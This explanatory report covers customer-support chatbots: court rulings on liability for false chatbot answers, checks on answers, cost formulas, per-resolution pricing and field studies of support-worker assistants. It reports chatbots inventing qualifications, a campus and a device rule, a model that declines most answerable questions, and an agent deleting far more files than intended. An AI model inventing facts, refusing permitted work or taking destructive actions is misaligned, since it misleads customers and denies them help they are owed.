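Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, although people often cite this case as an example of a language model making something up. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so a person may well have written the incorrect sentence. The tribunal's reasoning applies either way, because it rested on the airline's failure to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

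### Later rulings

A German court reached a similar result in a case that did involve a modern AI chatbot. In April 2025, the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, falsely stated that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, the chatbot gave a different one, which does not exist.

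The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and later published the judgment. According to Aesthetify, the chatbot drew only on the company's own web pages and list of common questions, and both sides agreed that these contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The model therefore probably filled a gap in these sources with false information.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's statements were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, even though no person had chosen the words. After the association's complaint, the company had quickly added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false claims. The court took this as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot and could have prevented such an obvious error before launch.

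Aesthetify also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. The court found no basis for this and held that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they think machines make fewer errors. It left open whether a firm would still be liable when a customer provokes a false answer with a leading question.

The court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Later that May, in LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held a search engine's operator directly liable for false claims about companies in its AI-written summaries, because the summaries were the operator's own content.

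A Chinese court reached a different decision in a case about a general chatbot. Sixth Tone reports that a man named Liang asked the chatbot about a university in June 2025. It described a campus that did not exist, insisted the campus was real, and then offered to compensate him if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, ruling that an AI system cannot make binding promises and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to speak for it. The law firm Gowling WLG says the judgment is final and describes the Chinese approach as based on fault.

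The difference may matter less for support than it seems, because Liang had asked a general chatbot about somebody else's university. A firm that puts a chatbot on its own support page to explain its own rules has a much weaker case for disowning the answers. But the ruling suggests that a chatbot's offer of a refund may not always bind the firm as a promise, even where the firm must pay for losses that its wrong information caused.

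The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Canadian and German cases and found no similar American decision as of June 2026. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, already prevents companies from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm had another cause or was not foreseeable.

### What checks can catch, and what they cost

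#### Citations

A link beside each claim helps only if the customer opens it and understands the page. The answer Moffatt received linked to the correct page, but the link prevented neither the mistake nor the liability. A link can also lead to an article that supports every word of the answer but covers the wrong version of the product.

Some firms may block any sentence without a source. This also blocks correct general advice that nobody has written down, such as restarting the laptop first.

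#### A second model that checks each claim

A second model that compares the draft with the retrieved passages can catch misreadings and invented rules. It would probably have stopped Sam's email if the passages had contained no limit on devices. It can't catch an answer that accurately repeats an outdated article, or detect a conflict between two articles if the search returned only one of them.

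The checker also makes mistakes. In the study by Leung and colleagues, the model that marked answers as wrong was given the correct answer, and the researchers still rejected 29 of the 406 verdicts they examined. A checker in live use has only the passages, so its task is harder.

Even a fairly accurate checker can block many good answers, because most answers are good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft answers contain an unsupported claim, and the checker catches 80% of these but also rejects 10% of the other 900. It blocks 80 bad answers and lets 20 reach customers. It also blocks 90 good answers, so 90 customers who could have had a good answer immediately have to wait for a support worker.

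Simple filters can also block true answers. Aesthetify's filter suppresses the German word for a medical specialist. This stops the false claims about the directors, but it would also block a true answer about any doctor at the company who holds the title.

#### Thresholds for declining

A system can estimate how likely its answer is to be right and decline if the estimate is too low. The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *b* the time that a right answer saves compared with a handover, and *h* the time that a wrong answer wastes. Answering is worthwhile on average if

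$$p\,b>(1-p)\,h,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{h}{b+h}$$

If a right answer saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 20, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer wastes an hour, the system should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer could wipe a laptop and destroy three 8-hour days of work, the threshold is about 99%. A single threshold for all requests will therefore be too strict for questions about opening hours and too lax for questions about factory resets.

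Training a model to decline when it lacks evidence can also make it decline many questions that the documents answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions whose answers were in the documents.

Suppose a support desk with those rates receives 1,000 questions, of which 100 have no answer in its articles. The trained model would correctly decline 89 of those 100, about 54 more than the original model would. But it would also leave 508 of the 900 answerable questions to support workers. The training mostly made the model answer less often, and did not make it better than other models at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

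Poor search results make unnecessary refusals more likely. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that when every retrieved document is irrelevant, models tend to decline even questions they could have answered correctly without any documents. A support system might therefore hand a simple question about connecting to Wi-Fi to staff because the search returned articles about printers.

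#### Approval before irreversible actions

The software around the model can block it from deleting data, closing an account or removing a login method until a person approves. Customers still get an answer, but those who write at night may wait until morning for the fix. If the support desk requires approval for every small change, it loses most of the time that automation saves, and people start approving requests without reading them.

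The person approving an action also has to see what it will do, because its name may look harmless. In the Claude Code accident, someone asked to approve "clean up the test copy" would probably have agreed. A preview listing 55,550 files when only about 7,300 were due for deletion would have looked wrong. Customers are often poor judges of technical steps, so a support worker should approve the riskiest ones. It is safer to make actions reversible where possible, for instance by disabling an account for a month before deleting it.

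#### Sampling transcripts

Support managers can read a sample of finished conversations and look for wrong answers. This blocks nothing, so it leaves no questions unanswered, but the customer has already received any error it finds. It also tends to miss rare errors. If a fraction *q* of conversations contains a certain error, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

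If an invented rule appears in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including it, and managers would have to read about 2,300 conversations for a 90% chance. They can improve their chances by choosing conversations where something looks wrong, such as a weak search result, a cancellation soon afterwards or a mention of a "policy" that appears in no article.

The reviewer also needs to know the right answer or look it up. Someone unfamiliar with Cursor's rules could have approved Sam's email because it was clear and answered the question.

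## How much does automation save per request?

An answering system usually costs far less per conversation than a support worker, but it also creates new costs. Support workers still have to finish the requests it can't solve and help the customers who come back. The firm also pays for the system's mistakes and for people to check its answers and keep its articles up to date.

### The cost of one request

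If every request goes to the answering system first, the average cost of a request is

$$C=a+(1-r)\,w\,(1+h)+r\,(e\,w+q\,L)+\frac{F}{N}$$

Here *a* is the price of one attempt by the system, *r* is the share of requests it closes without a person, and *w* is the cost of a request a support worker handles from the start. After a handover, the worker needs a fraction *h* more time than usual. Among the closed requests, a fraction *e* lead to repeat contacts that a person's answer would have avoided, and a fraction *q* cause an average loss of *L* through a wrong answer. *F* is the monthly cost of upkeep and supervision, which the firm spreads over its *N* requests.

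In an invented example, a firm receives 10,000 requests a month. Having people handle them costs $12 each, or $120,000 a month. The firm then buys a system that costs $1 per attempt and closes 60% of requests.

| Cost | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by the system | 10,000 × $1 | $10,000 |
| Requests passed to people | 4,000 × $12 | $48,000 |
| **Simple estimate** | | **$58,000** |
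| Excess repeat contacts | 15% of 6,000 × $12 | $10,800 |
| Extra time after handover | 19% of 4,000 × $12 | $9,120 |
| Losses from wrong answers | 1% of 6,000 × $200 | $12,000 |
| **Fuller estimate** | | **$89,920** |

The simple estimate gives a saving of 52%. The three further costs reduce it to 25%, or $30,080 a month.

Some of these inputs are better supported than others. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that chats at the shopping site Taobao lasted 19.1% longer when the system passed them to a person for technical reasons than when a person handled them throughout. The example uses that figure, but it covers the whole chat, including the system's part, so the worker's own time may have grown by less.

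The 15% for excess repeat contacts is probably too high. At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, but the system made no measurable difference to that rate. The formula should count only the excess, because answers from human staff fail too. With no excess, the saving in the example is 34%.

Losses from wrong answers are the hardest to estimate. Most wrong answers waste a few minutes of the customer's time, but the one in the Air Canada case cost the airline more than 800 Canadian dollars. If the average loss were $700 instead of $200, automation would save almost nothing.

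The most important assumption is how much paid work the closed requests would have taken. If the system closes 50% of requests instead of 60%, the saving falls to 16%, and if it closes only 31%, there is no saving. The price of an attempt, or any one of the three extra costs, would have to double to reduce the saving as much as that ten-point drop.

The saving also depends on how difficult the closed requests are. The example prices every request at $12, but systems tend to close the easy ones, which staff also finish quickly. Suppose the 6,000 closed requests would have cost $9 each and the other 4,000 would have cost $16.50, which still averages $12. The saving then falls to 9%.

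The table also leaves out *F*. One extra employee at the median US wage for computer support specialists costs about $5,000 a month before benefits. Two such people, one to edit articles and one to review conversations, would reduce the saving from 25% to 17%. A firm with 1,000 requests a month would save $3,008 before upkeep, which is less than one such employee's wage.

Upkeep can take a lot of work even when the subject is narrow. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a knowledge base of only 12 files, which answers questions about a referral programme that gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. The team checked 8,680 factual claims from support workers' past replies and found that about a quarter were not fully backed by the documents and customer records the system could use. Editors and developers then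 had to write down missing rules and give the system access to more data. Professional assessors also reviewed 674 of the system's answers to find recurring mistakes.

### Three counts of the same conversations

The 60% in the example is a deflection rate, and stricter counts of the same conversations give lower figures. Suppose the customer confirms that the problem is solved in 2,400 of the 6,000 closed conversations. In the other 3,600, the customer stops replying, and 900 of these customers come back within a week.

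| Measure | Conversations it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 6,000 that did not reach a person | 60% |
| Assumed resolution, less returns | 5,100 whose customers confirmed or stayed away | 51% |
| Confirmed resolution | 2,400 whose customers confirmed | 24% |

Deflection saves support workers' time even when the customer gives up, so managers have a reason to track it, but by that measure a firm could save the most by answering no one. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, told CX Dive that companies too often mistake containment (another word for deflection) for success. The customer is left with the unsolved problem. If it affects the firm at all, it does so later, when the customer cancels and nobody connects the cancellation with the chatbot.

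Counting only confirmed resolutions understates the true rate, because many customers whose problem is solved close the window without saying so. The firm can estimate the true rate by contacting a random sample of the silent customers. If half of the sample report that their problem is solved, the estimated rate in the example is about 42%.

Published studies also differ in how they count a customer's silence. Stoianov and colleagues report the share of conversations closed without a human agent and track repeat contacts separately. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) counts a session as automated if the customer stops replying, and treats any later message as the start of a new session.

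### Paying per resolution

These definitions also determine what firms pay, because several vendors now charge for each resolution. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* attributes the change to buyers' worries about the cost of tokens and predicts haggling over definitions.

The software company Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its answering system, Fin. An outcome includes any conversation in which the customer confirms the answer or goes 24 hours without asking for more help, so the firm using Fin also pays when a frustrated customer gives up. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. It also charges for a handover if the firm has set up a procedure that ends in one.

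HubSpot, which sells sales and support software, charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation counts as resolved if the system shared a source or carried out an action and the customer didn't ask for a person within 72 hours. It can still count if a support worker notices a bad answer and steps in. Negative feedback after the 72 hours doesn't affect whether it counts.

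Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a price of $2 for each request that its Help Agent resolves. For *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked the company exactly when it counts a request as resolved. The chat must include at least two turns, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. After two hours of silence, Salesforce treats the request as resolved. Martin asked whether this includes a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and a Salesforce executive replied that the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

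The next table applies these prices to the 10,000 requests in the example, excluding base fees. It assumes that all 6,000 closed conversations meet each vendor's conditions and that returning customers start a new conversation.

| Vendor | Price per resolution | Monthly bill | Bill per confirmed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 | $3,000 | $1.25 |
| Fin | $0.99 | $5,940 | $2.48 |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | $12,000 | $5.00 |

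When a customer's silence counts as success, a vendor can earn more by guessing at a fix than by asking a clarifying question. Under Fin's rules, the firm pays 99 cents if the customer leaves after the system guesses at a fix, but nothing if she leaves after it asks which error message she sees. A vendor paid this way also gains if customers find it hard to reach a person, although Fin by default transfers customers who seem frustrated to support staff at no charge. A vendor that exploited these rules could lose business once buyers checked their repeat contacts. Buyers can also ask for a contract that cancels the charge when a customer comes back within a week through any channel, including the phone.

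Other vendors require more than a customer's silence before they count a resolution as billable. Zendesk, another maker of support software, has a language model read each conversation after 72 hours of silence. Under the pricing tiers that Zendesk introduced on 18 May 2026, a resolution uses up some of the buyer's prepaid allowance only if the model finds that the system solved the problem. Zendesk calls these resolutions "verified" and the others "contained". Its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, shows $1.50 per automated resolution, but Zendesk refers customers to its sales staff for the price of each new tier. Atlassian also requires a complete answer and a model's verdict that the problem is solved, according to *About customer service agent resolutions*. Its system is free for now, but the company plans to charge per resolution. Each vendor's own software determines whether the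 vendor gets paid, so buyers still need to check a sample of resolutions.

Buyers also pay a premium to be charged only for resolved requests. Salesforce's alternative plan charges $0.10 per action, and looking up an answer in the knowledge base is one action. If each of the 10,000 requests took two actions, the bill would be $2,000, compared with $12,000 at $2 per resolution. The difference somewhat overstates the premium, because the $2 also covers data queries that can cost extra under the per-action plan.

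### What firms have saved

The best evidence comes from experiments that measure support workers' time. Stoianov and colleagues at the technology company T-Tech randomly assigned customers to their new system or to the company's older scripted chatbot. Each group had about 17,500 conversations over eight days.

| Outcome | Older chatbot | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
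| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Support workers' time per customer fell by 30.4%. Repeat contacts also fell, so the new system probably wasn't just turning people away. In a separate review, assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, close to the 1% in the worked example. Stoianov and colleagues don't report what those errors cost.

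The share of conversations that needed a person fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but the time workers spent fell by less than a third. Each remaining conversation therefore took roughly a third more of a worker's time than before, probably because the system closed the quicker ones and handovers add work. Multiplying the number of extra conversations closed by the firm's average cost per conversation would therefore have overestimated the saving.

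The experiment in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* compared automation against people working without it, a baseline closer to the worked example's. Workers' active time per customer fell 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. At Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that chats became only 3.2% shorter overall, because so few were suitable for the system in 2024.

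None of these experiments measured savings in money. Saving time lowers a firm's costs only if the firm then pays for fewer hours or avoids having to hire, and the figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Surveys of financial returns give a much less favourable picture. In July, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, reported that service departments had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, but only 24% of their leaders could show positive returns across their AI uses. In a separate Gartner analysis of 432 uses of AI in customer service, reported by CX Dive, about a quarter made money, a quarter lost money and 11% broke even, while leaders didn't know the return on the other 42%. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of 275 leaders surveyed in July and August 2026 had achieved the return they expected.

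These figures are compatible, because a project can make money and still fall short of expectations. They rest on managers' own accounts, and Gartner sells advice to the same managers. They also cover every use of AI in a service department, not only answering systems. But many managers have a reason to report success, so the large share who can't show any return is hard to dismiss.

Upkeep may explain part of the gap between the experiments and the surveys. Gibson reports that the most advanced organisations spend nearly 1.8 times as much on data and knowledge management as on AI applications. If the firm in the worked example followed that ratio, it would spend about $18,000 a month on upkeep in addition to the $10,000 for its system, and its saving would fall from 25% to 10%.

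### Will running costs rise?

The computing is cheap. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial of a sales system in which a conversation cost $0.06 with a specially trained model, $0.14 with a leading general model and $3.40 with a human sales worker. Support conversations may be longer, but even several times the models' costs would be well below the $0.99 or $2 that vendors charge. The difference pays for the surrounding software, failed attempts and the vendor's profit.

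A firm can also run a smaller model itself. T-Tech did this to control costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier. In a nine-day trial before the main experiment, its own model closed 84.4% of customers' conversations without a person, compared with 85.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Gartner (2026) forecast in January that the cost per automated resolution would exceed $3 by 2030, more than many firms pay for support workers in low-wage countries. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop selling below cost, and firms to automate harder requests, which use more tokens and need expensive specialists. Clark writes in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that a business also pays for search, oversight and the software that connects the parts.

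Alasdair Miller disputes the forecast in *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*. He blames spiralling costs on vendors and their relationships with customers rather than on the technology. Miller heads development at Sabio Group, a contact-centre firm with a commercial interest in that view.

At least one price has fallen instead. In April 2026, HubSpot replaced a charge of $1.00 per conversation with $0.50 per resolved conversation. HubSpot says its system resolves 65% of conversations, so the average price per conversation fell to about 33 cents. The forecast for 2030 could still be right, because a vendor may cut prices to win customers and raise them later.

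The effect of charging $3 per resolution depends on what support workers cost. In the worked example, it would raise the system's monthly bill from $10,000 to $18,000 and lower the saving from 25% to 18%. If support workers cost $3 per request instead of $12, the firm would spend $30,000 a month without the system and $38,980 with it, even at today's $1 per attempt. The system would save much less pay, but the losses from wrong answers would stay the same.

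### Does cheaper support bring more requests?

The calculation so far holds the number of requests at 10,000, but a faster and easier service may attract more. Someone who wouldn't wait twenty minutes on the phone to ask about a printer setting may ask a chatbot at midnight. The firm may also open support to customers on free plans whom it previously sent to a help page. If requests in the example rose by a third, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, the firm would again spend $120,000 a month, though it would help more people for that money.

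New requests are likely to be easier than the old ones, and therefore cheaper. Each one the system closes costs the firm in the example about $4.80, including repeat contacts and wrong answers. Easy requests also raise the closing rate, so a firm can report a better rate every month while its total costs go up.

There is little direct evidence of this effect in technical support. There is some evidence of a different effect, in which the automation's failures create work. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on automated phone systems, where failures to recognise speech increased demand for human agents. Gartner predicts that laws guaranteeing access to a person will increase the number of requests that people handle by 30% by 2028. In the worked example, that increase would reduce the closing rate to 48% and the saving to 15%.

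Other changes reduce the number of requests. In April, Gartner (2026) described AI as lowering contact volume. Firms' own systems may not account for all of that decline, because customers can now take support questions to a general chatbot. The 3,566 customers Gartner surveyed in early 2026 were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. Gartner found that use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022.

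A firm that compares this year's requests with last year's may credit its chatbot with problems that customers solved elsewhere, or blame it for extra requests caused by a faulty product update. A fairer test is to give the chatbot to a random half of customers for several months and compare total contacts per customer between the two halves across chat, email and phone.

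## What does an AI assistant change for the support workers who use it?

Support workers with an assistant still handle every request, so the assistant is useful only if it makes them faster or better at the job. In the largest study in technical support, workers with an assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. New workers gained much more, while the best workers barely got faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant in that study is now very old, and a more recent experiment at a shopping site found much smaller gains in speed.

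### An assistant in technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) follows 5,172 support workers at a large business software company and its subcontractors. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. The customers ran small businesses in the United States, and half of their chats were about payroll, taxes or account access. The average chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

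The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter, so the study began two years before the release of ChatGPT. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The assistant's makers trained the model further on past support chats, which were labeled with whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that worker a top performer.

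During a chat, the assistant showed the worker suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation. Some suggestions were just friendly phrases, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". Others depended on what the customer had written earlier. For example, a customer might complain that the software wouldn't track employees' hours on business trips. If the customer has the premium version, which includes that feature, the worker should look for a fault, but a customer with the standard version has to upgrade.

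Workers followed about 38% of the suggestions, and in 30% to 40% of chats the assistant offered none.

### Measuring the effect

The assistant's makers had only two trainers, who taught small groups in three-hour sessions. Managers sent members of the same team at different times so that enough people stayed behind to answer customers. The share of a team's workers with the assistant rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how each worker's results changed after getting the assistant with how other workers' results changed over the same months. They estimated

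$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta\,AI_{it}+\gamma X_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of problems that worker *i* solves per hour in month *t*. *α* is that worker's usual level, *δ* covers anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season, and *X* is the worker's experience in months. *AI* is 1 once the worker has the assistant and 0 before, so *β* is the assistant's effect. *ε* is the variation these terms don't explain.

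| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats that solved the problem | 82% | +1.3 points, which may be chance |
| Customers who would recommend the worker, minus those who would not | 80% | No real change |

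Nearly all of the gain came from workers finishing each chat sooner and handling more chats at once. They solved about the same share of problems.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, which weakens the estimate of a 15% gain. The workers they chose were already better than average, and without adjusting for individual ability and experience, the estimated gain is 24%. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when a worker's team started using the assistant instead of the date when the worker did, and the estimated effect was larger. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 workers, choosing half of them at random to get the assistant. The 22 workers whom the researchers could identify as having it improved by a similar amount. But the researchers couldn't tell from the records who was in the control group, so they compared those 22 with other colleagues.

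Some slightly different figures still circulate from an earlier draft. That 2023 draft, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reported a gain of 14% overall and 34% for new and low-skilled workers.

### New workers gained the most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, the share of problems they solved and their customer ratings before the assistant arrived. With the assistant, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the highest fifth solved no more than before. Experience had a separate effect, with workers in their first month gaining 0.7 problems per hour and those with more than a year in the job gaining nothing.

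New workers resolved about 1.8 problems per hour at first. Those with the assistant reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best workers to others. For example, good support workers often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but avoids fixing the wrong thing. After the assistant was introduced, the messages of low-skilled and high-skilled workers became more alike, with their average cosine similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61. Workers' English also became more fluent, especially in the Philippines. The researchers treat the similarity result as only suggestive, because a change in what customers ask about would also change the wording.

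The time saved also depended on the type of problem. Chats became about 10% shorter for the most common subjects, 14% for moderately rare ones, and 11% for the rarest. Even a new worker knows how to reset a password, so the assistant adds little there, and for very rare problems it has few past chats to learn from. It helped most with problems that had come up often at the company but not for that worker.

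With the assistant, the most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower customer ratings. The suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have accepted adequate replies instead of writing better ones. Like their colleagues, they followed more suggestions over time, although they had much less to gain.

### What happened when the assistant stopped working

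The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours at a time, once because an engineer's test crashed it, and these outages show how workers managed without it. If workers only copy its suggestions, they should slow down as soon as it fails.

When the assistant was down, workers who had used it for only a month were barely faster than before they had it. After three months of use they were clearly faster, which suggests that they had learned something. This improvement appeared only among workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month, and not among those who had mostly ignored them, however long they had had access.

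This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Outages were rare, and the estimates are imprecise. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the assistant was introduced, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Losing a useful tool shouldn't make anyone faster, so the chats during outages were probably different from the rest. The data also cover only the length of these chats, so workers could have become faster without getting better at solving problems.

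### Customers' tone and staff turnover

Support workers often take abuse from customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of each customer's messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average score was 0.14 before workers got the assistant, and it rose by 0.18 afterward. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and these requests fell by almost a quarter. The workers' own tone hardly changed, because they were already extremely polite.

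Customers were more polite but no more likely to recommend the worker, so they may not have been more satisfied. The change in tone still matters to workers, who read these messages all day.

Among workers with less than six months in the job, those with the assistant also had a lower rate of leaving, about 10 percentage points below the 25% rate for those without it. This could be valuable to firms, because industry estimates put yearly turnover in contact centres at 60% and the cost of each departure at $10,000 to $20,000. However, a person leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same worker before and after getting the assistant. If managers gave the assistant first to people they expected to stay, the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

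### A randomised experiment at Taobao

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support workers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave a random 2,895 of them an assistant based on its Qwen language models. Random assignment avoided the problem of managers choosing who gets the assistant. The workers handled refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees after a sale, not technical support. This experiment was separate from the one on Taobao's answering system described earlier.

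For each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's issue was and what to do about it. The worker could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. On an average day, workers with access used a suggestion in 29% of their chats. About 18% of them never used one, and 6% used one in every chat.

Because many workers ignored the assistant, giving people access had a much smaller effect than using it. Ni and colleagues estimate the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused:

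$$\text{effect of use}=\frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{increase in the share of chats with a suggestion used}}$$

Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and raised use by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect of use is 0.042 / 0.228, or about 0.18 points. This estimate is valid only if access has no effect on workers who don't use the assistant. Ni and colleagues found no change in results among workers who never used it.

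| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of a chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (average 3.46 out of 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings with one or two stars (average 35%) | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days (average 38%) | No change | No change |

A firm deciding whether to buy an assistant should look mainly at the effect of access, because it can't assume that every worker will use the suggestions. The effect of use is the estimated change if workers went from using a suggestion in none of their chats to using one in all of them. It applies only to workers like those who took up the assistant in the experiment.

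Customers gave better ratings but came back about the same issue just as often. Ni and colleagues point out that Taobao's procedures limit what a worker can offer, and the assistant did not change those procedures. It could help a worker explain a refund rule sooner and more clearly, but the customer still got the same refund.

Workers with the assistant replied faster and sent more messages for each one they received. Their customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often answered just "yes" or "okay". The assistant did not noticeably reduce the time workers spent typing.

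### Why did the best-rated workers do worse?

Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows the effect of access for each group.

| Earlier customer ratings | Chats in which workers used a suggestion | Customer rating | Length of a chat | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | −5.7% | No clear change |
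| Second | 25% | +0.19 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Middle | 22% | +0.08 | −2.3% | No clear change |
| Fourth | 18% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | No clear change | +0.9 points |

By the end of the experiment, the lowest-rated workers' ratings had risen and the best-rated workers' ratings had fallen, though the best-rated workers still scored higher. The best-rated workers' customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same issue.

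Ni and colleagues favour the explanation that the assistant encouraged the top fifth of workers to multitask more. Taobao's workers handle two or three chats at once. When the top fifth used the assistant, they spent an estimated 27% more time away from each chat while they answered other customers, and their total response time rose by 9%. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes. The 27% estimate is imprecise, and Ni and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with their explanation rather than proof of it. They found little support for other explanations, such as the top workers getting harder cases, worse suggestions or more chats.

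Chance may account for part of the pattern in ratings. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so some workers must have landed in the lowest fifth after an unlucky month and would have improved anyway, while some in the highest fifth had been lucky and would have slipped. Comparing each fifth with its own control group would remove this effect, but the adjustments that Ni and colleagues list for these estimates cover only individual workers, days and recent working conditions. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth (0.81) is also almost the same as the raw rise in those workers' ratings (0.80), so it makes no allowance for a natural rebound. However, Ni and colleagues report that the results hold when they rank workers by other measures, such as speed. The objection also applies less to the increase in repeat contacts, because they did not rank workers by that measure.

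### How the experiments compare

| | Software company | Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Technical support for small businesses | Refunds, exchanges and other after-sales issues |
| Period | 2020–21 | Early 2024 |
| Who got the assistant first | Managers chose | Random |
| Average chat | About 40 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Effect of access on chat length | −8.5% | −1.1% |
| Effect on customers' ratings | None | Small improvement |
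| Effect on whether the problem was solved | No clear change | No change |
| Best workers | Small fall in quality | Fall in quality |

In both studies, weaker workers gained the most, the quality of the best workers' support fell, and customers were not clearly more likely to get their problems solved. The results differed mainly on speed, with the average chat becoming 3.7 minutes shorter at the software company but only about five seconds shorter at Taobao.

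The kind of work probably explains much of this difference. A payroll fault can take half an hour to diagnose, and finding the right article early can save several minutes. At Taobao, workers identified the average issue in 36 seconds and then followed a standard procedure. They already had a searchable library of prepared replies, so the assistant replaced a tool that did part of the same job. The Taobao experiment also lasted only four weeks, and workers were still using the assistant more each week when it ended.

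The difference in ratings may come from where each company's ratings started. Most customers of the software company would already have recommended the worker who helped them, so there was little room for improvement. At Taobao, a third of the customers who left a rating gave one or two stars.

A smaller experiment supports the finding about new workers. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a 2026 *Management Science* paper by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas. They studied 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations at a company that delivers prepared meals. During 2021, the company gave its chat workers an assistant on randomly chosen dates. Workers then replied 22% faster on average, and brand-new workers an estimated 70% faster. Having the assistant was equivalent to nearly five months of experience for a new worker.

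Zhang and Narayandas also found limits like those at Taobao. Customers who complained repeatedly, for example about late deliveries, became hardly any happier, because a better-worded reply did not fix the deliveries. When a chatbot had already failed to help, a very fast reply from a person could backfire, because the customer suspected it was the chatbot again.

An assistant does not narrow skill gaps in every kind of work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reviews some studies in which AI helped experts most and others in which it slowed them down. Support is a good candidate for narrowing the gap, because an experienced colleague has usually solved the same problem before and the assistant can learn from that chat. When a problem is new to everyone, the assistant has no such chat to learn from.

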